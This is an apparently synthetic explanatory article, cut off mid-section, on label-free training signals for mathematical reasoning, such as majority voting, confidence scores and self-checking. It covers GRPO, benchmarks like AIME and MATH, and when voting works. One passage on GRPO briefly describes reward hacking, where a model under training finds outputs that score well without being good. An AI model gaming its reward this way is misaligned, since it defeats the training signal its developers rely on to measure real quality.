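# Majority voting and other label-free training signals in mathematics, and whether they need a unique answer

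## Supervising a model without an answer key

Developers train language models to solve mathematics problems largely with an answer key. A program compares the model's answer with the stored correct one, and training makes the model more likely to produce solutions whose answers match. A label-free signal replaces the key with a score that a program computes for the model's output without a reference answer or human judgement of that output. The simplest such signal counts how many of the model's other attempts at the same problem ended in the same answer. Researchers use these scores to choose one answer out of many, to train models and to evaluate them. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems that end in one short answer, usually a number, so it is unclear how much of it applies to tasks such as essay writing, where good responses differ from one another.

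### Sampling solutions and extracting answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Running the model twice on the same problem therefore tends to give two different solutions, which researchers call samples. A setting called the temperature controls how much samples vary. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it takes unlikely tokens more often.

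In mathematics a sample usually contains working as well as an answer, and the working helps the model reach the right answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter model on school word problems. It solved 20.6% of them when it wrote out the steps first, and 5.2% when it had to give the final answer directly.

Suppose Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. How many different groups of two can he choose? One sample might add one all-yellow pair to six pairs of different colours and get 7. Another might list the pairs and also get 7, while a third treats the yellow marbles as distinguishable and gets 15. These texts are long and have hardly a line in common, so a program that receives them needs a rule for finding the part that matters.

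The marble problem comes from a dataset that supplied such a rule. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues put every final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it, so that a program can extract the answer. The program treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, ignores spaces, and accepts answers with or without units and polynomial factors in any order. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, describes a cruder rule for school word problems, which takes the last number in the text as the answer.

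Extracting only the final answer discards the working. Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and that these count as correct when only final answers are compared.

### Gold labels and three benchmarks

A gold label is the trusted reference answer or judgement against which researchers measure accuracy. Trust is a matter of degree, as the making of GSM8K shows. Cobbe and colleagues released this dataset of 8,500 school word problems (7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing), each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Hired workers wrote the problems and solutions. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team repaired or discarded any problem whose answers differed. When the team repeated the exercise on a smaller subset, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. GSM8K's answer key therefore rests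 partly on agreement among solvers, although these solvers were separate people and a model's samples all come from one model.

MATH, the dataset of Hendrycks and colleagues, is harder. It holds 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus and five levels of difficulty. The team gave several university students 20 test problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on the full test. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports 51.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and within another year the best models scored above 95% on MATH-500, a set of 500 of the test problems that many later experiments use.

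The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), set by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), gives entrants three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. The strongest entrants go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for six written proofs over two days. Researchers have adopted AIME as a standard test for language models but use the Olympiad much less, in good part because a program can mark an integer. A year's two AIME papers contain only 30 problems, so a single run is a noisy measurement. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, therefore generate 32 solutions to each problem and report the average accuracy.

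Gold labels don't have to be numbers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) worked partly with pairs of chatbot replies, labeled by which reply is more helpful and harmless. Because this can't be calculated, they used the majority verdict of four human judges as the gold label for testing. They treated a single judge's verdict as an ordinary human label, less authoritative than the gold label.

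### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. *Tulu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the case where a fixed program does the scoring and gives a reward only for a correct response. Its training set had about 15,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, each with a reference answer. A further 15,000 prompts gave instructions with constraints that a program can test, and these came with a small checking program instead of a reference answer. A verifiable reward therefore requires some way to check whether a response is correct, most commonly, but not always, by comparing it with a stored answer.

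Most label-free research has adopted Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a version of the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. When a gold label is available, one round goes as follows.

1. Sample a group of solutions to one problem from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each and compare it with the gold label. A match earns a reward of 1, anything else 0.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each solution's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage.
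4. Adjust the weights so that solutions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

In symbols, a solution with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ solutions has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose 4 solutions out of 16 are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. When all 16 are correct, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15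 times in 16 attempts.

GRPO uses two limits to keep the adjustment in step 4 from becoming too large. It caps the benefit of changing any token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and it applies a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a reference copy. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older algorithm that GRPO modifies, also trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

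*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied this simple scheme to a large model straight after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from web pages and books. The team skipped the usual next stage, fine-tuning on worked examples, although the pretraining text already contained a good deal of mathematics and written-out reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 samples per question. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format of the response, and did not assess the reasoning. Over the course of training, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most frequent answer among several samples, which needs no answer key, raised it to 86.7%.

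GRPO computes advantages the same way wherever the rewards come from. If a program gives a reward of 1 to every solution that reaches the model's most frequent answer, the same formula applies and the weights are still updated. This makes label-free training possible, but it also exposes it to its main danger, reward hacking, in which the model under training finds outputs that score well without being good. The DeepSeek team avoided using a trained model to score reasoning problems because they had seen this happen, and they warned that rewards from a model become easier to exploit as training goes on. Label-free signals also come from a model, usually the one being trained.

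### Why researchers want to do without the key

The most obvious reason to train without an answer key is the expense of producing one. MATH could draw on decades of competition papers, but GSM8K required paying people to write thousands of problems and paying others to solve them again. A model also needs problems near the limit of its ability, since it learns nothing from those it always solves, and as models improve, fewer people can answer such problems. He and colleagues describe the cost of the human labour needed to extend labelled training in this way as prohibitive.

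Many tasks have never had an answer key. A program can check an integer or run code against tests, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training on human preferences, concludes that verifiable rewards apply only where such objective checks exist, and that even there they usually capture a narrow notion of quality. For subjective tasks, developers still rely on people to compare responses, or on a model trained to imitate those comparisons. The DeepSeek team reported that they could not build a dependable reward for writing, so for tasks like it they used human annotation and ran reinforcement learning only briefly.

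The most ambitious reason to train without an answer key is to supervise models that surpass their human supervisors. If nobody can reliably tell a good output from a bad one, human labels introduce errors. Wen and colleagues point to earlier findings that models copy the mistakes in human demonstrations and learn to exploit flaws in human feedback. They also asked five annotators to read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and say which one the man wrote. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answers could be checked. The annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test examples, while a language model supplied with gold labels reached 80%. Training on the annotators' labels would have meant learning from people less accurate than the model.

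A signal meant to save money only has to do roughly as well as a key that someone could have written, but one meant to supervise a model beyond human ability has to stay accurate where no one can check it, which makes it hard to test. Researchers usually work with problems that do have a key, train or label without it, and then use it to measure accuracy. This is a sensible design, though it gives direct evidence only about problems people can already solve. An experiment can also depend on the key before that final measurement. Rahman and colleagues kept problems solved between 1 and 15 times in 16, which requires knowing the right answers, and they used the same filtered pool to test label-free rewards. In real use there would be no hidden key, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that failures could then go unnoticed.

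### Four kinds of label-free signal

**Agreement among samples.** Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, samples many solutions to one problem and uses the most common final answer in place of the missing reference answer. The method assumes that an answer many samples agree on is more likely to be correct.

A program computes a **confidence** score from the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens as it wrote. The score is high when the model concentrated its probability on a few options, on the assumption that it is more often right when it does so.

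In **self-checking**, the model judges whether a finished solution, often one of its own, is correct. This can help because checking a solution is sometimes much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku grid.

Coherence among a model's judgements can serve as a training signal. The model labels a collection of claims as true or false, and a program scores how well the labels fit together. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen and colleagues, searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict one another.

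None of these signals provides outside evidence that an answer is right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, says that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness", and the same is true of a model's confidence and its evaluation of its own work. Each signal is useful only to the extent that it correlates with accuracy, and that correlation may be unusually strong in mathematics.

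He et al. observe that mathematics suits agreement methods such as voting because its answers have a clear format, while many general tasks offer no suitable criterion for a vote. For example, no two of a hundred good essays on one subject will match. A confidence score can be computed from a single essay, without comparing it to others. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training with few labels, similarly distinguishes between methods that rebuild a temporary answer key from the model's responses and methods that don't compare answers. Which of these signals need the problem to have one right answer, and which have only been tested on problems that do?

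## What "one checkable answer" means

An AIME problem has one correct answer, and a program can check a response against it. The phrase "one checkable answer" combines at least five properties, and a label-free method may need only some of them.

1. A question has a *unique answer* if all correct responses to it give the same final answer.
2. It has an *equality test* if some procedure can take two responses and decide whether they give the same answer.
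3. It has a *checker* if some procedure can take a single response and decide whether it is correct, without comparing it with other responses.
4. It leaves *room for errors* if many different wrong answers are possible, so that mistaken responses need not coincide.
5. A model has a *correct lead* on it if the model's samples are correct more often than they give any single wrong answer.

A checker counts here only if it works without an answer key, because any equality test could check answers if it had the key. Whether the correct answer gets the most votes depends on the model as well as the question, so it may win with a strong model but not with a weak one.

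### How the properties come apart

None of these properties guarantees another. Suppose a student's proof contains exactly one mistake, a division by zero in the fourth line, and the question is why the proof fails. The answer is unique because every correct response identifies that mistake. But one response might be "line four divides by something that could be zero" and another "you can't cancel x − y when x equals y". A program that compares text would not match them. Formulas can cause a similar problem. Each of the 25 research-level problems in *Riemann-Bench* (2026) has a unique solution that is a finite formula, but the benchmark needs special programs to recognise equivalent ways of writing it.

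An equality test can also exist when a question has no agreed answer and nothing to check responses against. For example, if the question is which of two paintings, A or B, is more beautiful, a program can still tell whether any two responses match.

Many different programs can correctly sort a list, and running one on a few lists exposes most mistakes, so the task of writing such a program has a reasonable checker but no unique answer. The question "Will it rain in Oslo next Tuesday?" has a unique answer, and it is easy to test whether two responses match, but nobody can check a response before Tuesday.

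An AIME problem has 999 possible wrong answers, a four-option question has three, and a yes-or-no question has one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared AIME with GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, using 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. In all six pairings of a model and a prompting style, agreement among the samples better predicted whether the most frequent answer was right on AIME (rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). The two tests also differ in subject, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of possible answers, but the difference is in the direction expected if agreement is more informative when more wrong answers are possible.

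Models can make the same error even when many wrong answers are possible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On four-option questions, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a second collection, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. More options reduced the overlap, but by much less than chance would predict. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate, 87%, for multiple-choice questions on law. These comparisons are between different models, and samples from a single model have even more in common. On hard mathematics, however, errors sometimes do spread out. In a case study on the 2024 AIME problems, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found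 that a 7-billion-parameter model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its responses.

For a question with one correct answer $a^*$, *Label-free steering* (2026) gives an exact measure of the correct lead, which it calls the answer margin:

$$\Delta = p(a^*) - \max_{a \neq a^*} p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability that a sample from the model ends in the answer $a$. If 30% of samples are correct and the most common wrong answer takes 20%, the margin is 0.10. The correct answer leads even though 70% of the samples are wrong. For a question with several correct answers, the natural extension is to add up their probabilities before subtracting. A model can then have a correct lead while its most frequent single answer is wrong, because the correct samples are split among several answers.

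Samples alone can't show whether a model's most probable answer is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways the most frequent answer can be wrong. The sample may not represent what the model usually answers, and drawing more samples corrects that. Or the model's most probable answer may itself be wrong, and then more samples only make it look more secure. The second case is common on hard questions. Ding found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA question, the majority was wrong 48% of the time.

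### Nine cases

The table applies the five properties to nine kinds of task.

| Task | Unique answer | Equality test | Checker | Room for errors | Correct lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problem | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes: 999 wrong integers | Often on easy problems, less often on hard ones |
| "Name a prime between 20 and 30" | No: 23 and 29 | Yes | Yes | A little: seven wrong integers in the range | Very likely |
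| Counterexample to a false claim | Usually not | Usually | Usually | Yes | Depends on difficulty |
| Proof | No | No | Only in a formal language | Yes | Depends on difficulty |
| Four-option question | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No: three wrong options | Depends on difficulty |
| Yes-or-no forecast | Yes | Yes | Not before the event | No: one wrong answer | Only if the model is right more than half the time |
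| Program | No | Partly | Yes, as far as the tests reach | Yes | Depends on difficulty |
| Translation | No | No | No | Yes | Hard to define |
| Poem | No | No | No | Hard to define | Hard to define |

If an AIME problem asks for the solution of an equation, a program can check an answer by substituting it back in. But if the problem asks how many arrangements satisfy some condition, confirming the count usually means solving the problem again.

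The claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every whole number $n$ holds from 0 to 39 and fails at 40, where the value is 41 × 41. It also fails at every positive multiple of 41, so the request for a counterexample has infinitely many correct answers. To check one, a program only has to find a factor. Numerical counterexamples are easy to compare, but counterexamples such as networks of points and lines are harder because two people may label the same network differently.

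The usual practice of extracting a final answer doesn't work for proofs. Valid and invalid proofs all end in the statement that the question asked for, so a matching ending doesn't show that a proof is valid. A program can check every step if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, but otherwise someone has to read it.

Programs fall in between. Two correct programs may share almost no code, but one can run them and compare what they do. However, a set of tests catches only the mistakes its author thought to test for.

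Translations and poems raise a different difficulty, because the definitions rely on the word "correct". A translation that drops a "not" is plainly wrong, but some acceptable translations are better than others, and readers may disagree about which. Poems are hardly ever wrong. For such tasks, it is more useful to ask whether a signal favours better responses over worse ones.

### Mathematics problems with several correct answers

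Many mathematics problems lack a unique answer, but people who assemble training data tend to remove them. For *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) filtered public collections down to 250,000 problems for reinforcement learning, and required each problem to "admit a single correct answer". Their filters flagged about 117,000 multiple-choice questions, 88,000 questions with several parts, 40,500 proofs and 6,300 true-or-false or yes-or-no questions, with some problems counted in more than one category. The team then rewrote 47,000 of the multiple-choice questions without the options, so wrong answers were no longer limited to the ones listed.

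*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a paper on training a reasoning model, reports excluding the same kinds of question. The developers also gave each remaining problem to DeepSeek-R1 up to eight times and kept only those where the majority answer was correct. This step was meant to catch faulty questions and answers, but it also selects for problems where a strong model's most common answer is correct. Mathematics is therefore a tidy testing ground partly because of how the problems are selected.

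The wording of a problem also affects whether it has a unique answer. A problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is to find the smallest possible value of a quantity that depends on how one fills an *n* × *n* grid with numbers. In one benchmark, the unique answer is the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. *MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) instead requires a grid that attains this value. The mirror image of any such grid also attains it, so this version has several correct answers.

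Balunović and colleagues read about 3,500 competition problems to find 121 whose solutions are objects that a program can check. For 56 of these, any object with the right properties is correct. One of them is to find a 10 × 10 table of numbers with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and rank at most 3, meaning that every row is a combination of the same three rows. Putting (*i* − *j*)² in row *i* and column *j* works, and doubling every entry gives another solution. The checker is a function that returns 1 if a table meets all the conditions and 0 if it doesn't, so it doesn't require a known solution. Checkers can still contain errors, and after publication the team dropped five problems and corrected the checkers of five more.

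In other benchmarks, the valid answers differ in quality. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) sets 69 construction tasks for which no answer is known to be the best possible. One asks for a network with as many points as possible, in which each point has at most four neighbours and a path of at most five links joins any two points. GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, produced a valid network of 203 points. The largest published one has 364, so the answer scored 203/364, or about 0.56. Like open-ended tasks, these have many acceptable answers of differing quality, but a program can measure that quality exactly.

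A checker can exist for a problem that nobody has solved. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 problems, most of them unsolved, with three kinds of check. In some, the solver must find an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, and a program compares the formula's value with that decimal to up to 20 digits. In others, the solver must find an object that beats the best published one, or any object with certain properties. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, each found three results that were new to mathematics.

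A proof has to be read to be graded, so *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade proofs of 100 olympiad problems against a scoring guide. For half of the problems, it also required an explicit object that a program could check. Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO combines three of the cases in the table. It asks for the minimum number of tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid under certain rules. The number, 2112, is unique and a program could check it, but it could also be a guess. The proof that no smaller number will do can take many forms. The benchmark also asks for a tiling of a smaller grid, which has several correct versions and is easy to check. When a proof earned a high grade but the object failed its check, the team often found a hidden gap in the proof, so the grader alone would have been too generous.

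A model can keep giving the same answer to a question that has several correct ones. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave models short number sequences with more than one valid continuation. After 7, 11, 15, for example, the next number is 19 under one rule on the list that the models received and 15 under another. The researchers asked for the next number and, in a separate conversation, for the rule. GPT-4's two responses matched 82% of the time, compared with about 15% if it had picked at random among the valid options. The researchers had set the temperature to 0, which favours consistency, and an earlier model that they examined more closely still gave substantial probability to the alternatives.

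### The argument in numbered premises

The case for expecting label-free signals to fail outside mathematics can be put in three premises and a conclusion.

1. A label-free signal helps only if what it rewards goes with correctness.
2. In mathematics it does, because correct solutions meet in one answer while wrong ones scatter.
3. In open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable responses that differ in substance, good responses do not meet.
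4. Label-free signals therefore fail on open-ended tasks.

Premise 1 has theoretical support from He and colleagues, who show that rewarding agreement or confidence pushes a model towards the answers it already preferred. This helps if those answers were mostly right and hurts if they were mostly wrong. To refute the premise, someone would have to show that a signal with no tendency to favour correct responses still raises accuracy on new problems across several model families.

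Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, examined a training batch of 256 problems in which the most frequent answer was wrong for 76. They estimated that the update from the whole batch would still make the model more likely to answer correctly on 82% of those 76. The updates from wrong labels pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while those from correct labels shared a direction. If this holds generally, a reward has to correlate with correctness across a batch but can be wrong on many individual problems.

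Premise 2 goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced voting over a model's samples. Wang, Wei and colleagues reasoned that a complex problem usually allows several ways of thinking that lead to its "unique correct answer", and hypothesised that correct reasoning agrees on a final answer more often than incorrect reasoning. The premise contains a factual claim and a causal one, and different evidence would count against each.

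The factual claim is false when more solutions reach the same wrong answer than reach the correct one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty, so the claim may hold for easy mathematics but not for hard mathematics.

The causal claim is that the signals work because correct solutions reach the same answer. A good test would stay within mathematics but use problems without a unique answer, for instance by training on construction problems like those of Balunović and colleagues and using their checkers only to measure accuracy afterwards. If a label-free signal worked as well there as on AIME problems of similar difficulty, the unique answer could not explain its success.

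To refute premise 3, researchers would need to find something measurable on which good responses to an open-ended task agree and bad ones don't. Two good translations may share few phrases and still agree about who did what to whom. Wang, Wei and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, but said it could in principle extend to free text, given a good measure of whether two responses agree or contradict each other. The resemblance would have to be greater among better responses, because a model with a habitual style produces similar essays whether or not they are good.

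Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow for every signal. Premises 2 and 3 are about whether answers agree, but a confidence score does not depend on agreement and could in principle be higher for better essays. To cover such signals, the argument needs the further premise that a label-free signal can track correctness only through agreement on one answer. A signal that compares no answers but still picks out the responses people judge better on an open-ended task would refute that premise.

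## Majority voting: when the most frequent answer is right

Majority voting needs only a model, a rule for extracting answers and a way to tell whether two answers match. It is also the easiest label-free signal to analyse, because its success on a question depends only on the probability the model gives each possible answer.

### Self-consistency

When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, researchers usually had a model choose the most probable token at every step, which gives one solution per problem. Self-consistency instead samples several solutions and picks the most frequent final answer.

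1. Show the model a few problems with worked solutions (eight for arithmetic), then the new problem, so that it writes out its own steps.
2. Sample many solutions at a temperature above zero. For PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, the team drew 40 solutions at a temperature of 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer from each solution and discard the working.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

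If the $m$ samples end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

The term in the sum is 1 when sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $a$. The arg max is the answer with the most votes, and computing it requires no reference answer.

On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, a record in 2022. Weaker models gained less. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting also helped outside mathematics, raising PaLM-540B's accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole solution, adjusted for length, scored 74.1% on GSM8K. This was practically the same as the plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities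 to its right and wrong solutions.

Wang and colleagues restricted the method to a fixed set of answers because a program can't count votes without knowing which answers match. They also appeal to a unique correct answer to explain why the most frequent answer tends to be right, but this explanation doesn't account for the wrong answers.

### How much voting adds for newer models

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests majority voting over 512 samples on recent contests, including AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The table gives the results for three open models.

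| Model | Contest | One sample | Vote of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% |

Gains of 5 to 14 points are substantial, but they require a lot of computation. Raising the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 extra solutions per question and 100 million extra tokens.

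Much of the benefit comes from the first few samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open models on 150 problems from five contests, including AIME 2026. GPT-OSS-20B scored 78.0% with a majority vote over eight samples and 81.3% with 16, while Qwen3-30B scored 84.0% and 84.2%.

Voting adds less when a model is nearly always right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared four models that write a long chain of reasoning before answering with four that don't. On MATH-500, the reasoning models got 95% to 96% of problems right with one sample, and voting over eight samples added 1.1 points on average. The others started between 84% and 90% and gained 3.5 points. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, so the reasoning models gained less mostly because they had fewer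 errors to correct. Outside mathematics, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 on the American law school admission test. The model scored 97.4% both with one sample and with a vote over five, because it repeated its few wrong answers in all five samples.

### The jury theorem

The mathematics of voting goes back to an essay that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of jurors choose between two options, one of which is right. Each juror is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

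$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

As the jury grows, this probability rises towards 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below one half. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of three reaches the right verdict 65% of the time, a jury of 25 about 85% and a jury of 101 98%.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability as votes are added, so a large enough vote almost always returns the most probable answer. Majority voting therefore works when the answer margin $\Delta$, the right answer's probability minus that of the most probable wrong answer, is positive.

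Once the model, prompt and question are fixed, the samples are independent, because the program draws each with fresh random numbers and no solution affects another. But Condorcet's $p$ varies from question to question. Suppose a model's samples are right 60% of the time overall on a test of yes-or-no questions. If $p$ is 0.6 on every question, accuracy approaches 100% as more samples vote. If $p$ is 1 on three fifths of the questions and 0 on the rest, accuracy stays at 60% however many samples vote. In the second case, errors are perfectly correlated across the test, because the samples are all wrong on the same questions.

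### Three votes

Three invented questions show what decides the outcome. The figures for 40 samples are approximate and assume that a program breaks ties at random.

| Question | Right samples | Wrong samples | Vote of 40 is right | Very large vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% on one answer | Six answers at 10% each | About 99% | Almost always |
| B | 40% on one answer | One answer at 45%, the other 15% scattered | About 37% | Almost never |
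| C | 23 and 29 at 30% each | 27 at 40% | About a third | Almost never |

Questions A and B both have a unique answer, and a single sample has a 40% chance of being right on each. In A, the right answer gets about four times as many votes as any other answer, so 40 samples are nearly always enough to identify it. In B, one wrong answer is more common than the right one, at 45%, so the vote becomes less accurate as samples are added. The decline is slow because the margin is only −0.05. The vote is right about 37% of the time with 40 samples and about 4% with 1,000. For voting to work, a question therefore needs a unique answer and wrong answers varied enough that none is more common than the right one.

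Question C asks for a prime between 20 and 30. A single sample is right 60% of the time, which would be enough for Condorcet's theorem if the program counted right answers against wrong ones. But it counts votes for each answer separately, so the correct votes split between 23 and 29, and 27, which is 3 × 9, wins with 40%. The voted answer is therefore nearly always wrong, even though most samples are right. Testing each answer for primality would avoid the problem, and so would asking for the smallest prime in the range, which has only one right answer.

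Majority voting can work without a unique correct answer. Suppose 23 and 29 are both correct and 27 is wrong. If the model answers 23 in 50% of samples, 29 in 30% and 27 in 20%, the vote returns 23, which is correct. Having several correct answers makes voting less reliable because it splits the correct votes, but the result is still right whenever one correct answer gets more votes than every wrong answer.

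### Why samples share errors

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether question B describes real models, that is, whether a stable preference for a wrong answer is enough to explain why a model's samples agree on it. They ran five open models four times on each question from AIME and GPQA Diamond, the four-option science test, with 32 samples per run. For each run, they used only the other runs to estimate the model's accuracy on the question and its preference among the wrong answers. They then simulated independent samples with those probabilities and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement.

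The simulation reproduced nearly all the observed agreement for every model on both tests. It was a weaker fit for data that Ding had released from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where fixed preferences accounted for 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. But 53 people had collected those data with their own prompts, so the model's preferences may have shifted between runs. A simulation that allowed for such shifts produced more agreement than was observed. In the controlled experiment, at least, samples agree on wrong answers as independent draws from a lopsided distribution would.

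Reasoning models make these distributions more lopsided. To isolate the effect, Althoubi used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning from the same weights. He measured the chance that two wrong samples for one question give the same answer:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ the number that gave the particular wrong answer $a$. If three of four wrong samples say 12 and the fourth says 15, $C$ is 6/12, or 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised the average for the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.14 to 0.26 on AIME. It rose in all ten comparisons across the two models and five tests. It also rose in all nine comparisons with enough data when he looked only at problems that both modes often got wrong, which rules out the explanation that reasoning merely leaves harder problems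 behind.

Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to coincide on problems where fewer than half its samples are correct. On its own this would make voting worse, but reasoning also makes the models right more often, and the share of such problems fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancel.

On difficult questions, voting can hurt more often than it helps. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote and a single sample on each GPQA Diamond problem. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for one small model and 65.7% for another. Overall accuracy can still rise, because the gains on some problems can be larger than the losses on others. Voting can lose at most 20 points on a problem that a model answers correctly 20% of the time, but it can gain 50 on one that the model answers correctly half the time. In tests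 by Fu and colleagues, voting raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on the same benchmark from 62.8% to 72.5%.

### "Consensus is Not Verification"

The most direct attack on voting outside mathematics comes from Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They took five open models with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters and drew 25 samples per question at each of two temperatures, 0.7 and 1.0. They also pooled the models' samples into votes of 125. Every question had two possible answers, and the questions came from four benchmarks:

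- Com2Sense, which asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense (100 questions)
- BoolQ, a set of factual yes-or-no questions (100)
- the yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (35)
- Predict-the-Future, a new set of forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended (100).

The team compared five voting rules. The first was the plain majority. The second took the answer given with the highest stated confidence, and the third weighted each vote by its stated confidence. The fourth weighted each vote by how popular the model predicted that answer would be. The fifth, the "surprisingly popular" rule, chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes, but the average prediction is that 92% will. "No" then gets 20% of the votes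 against a predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks it. This works because the people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know how common the mistake is.

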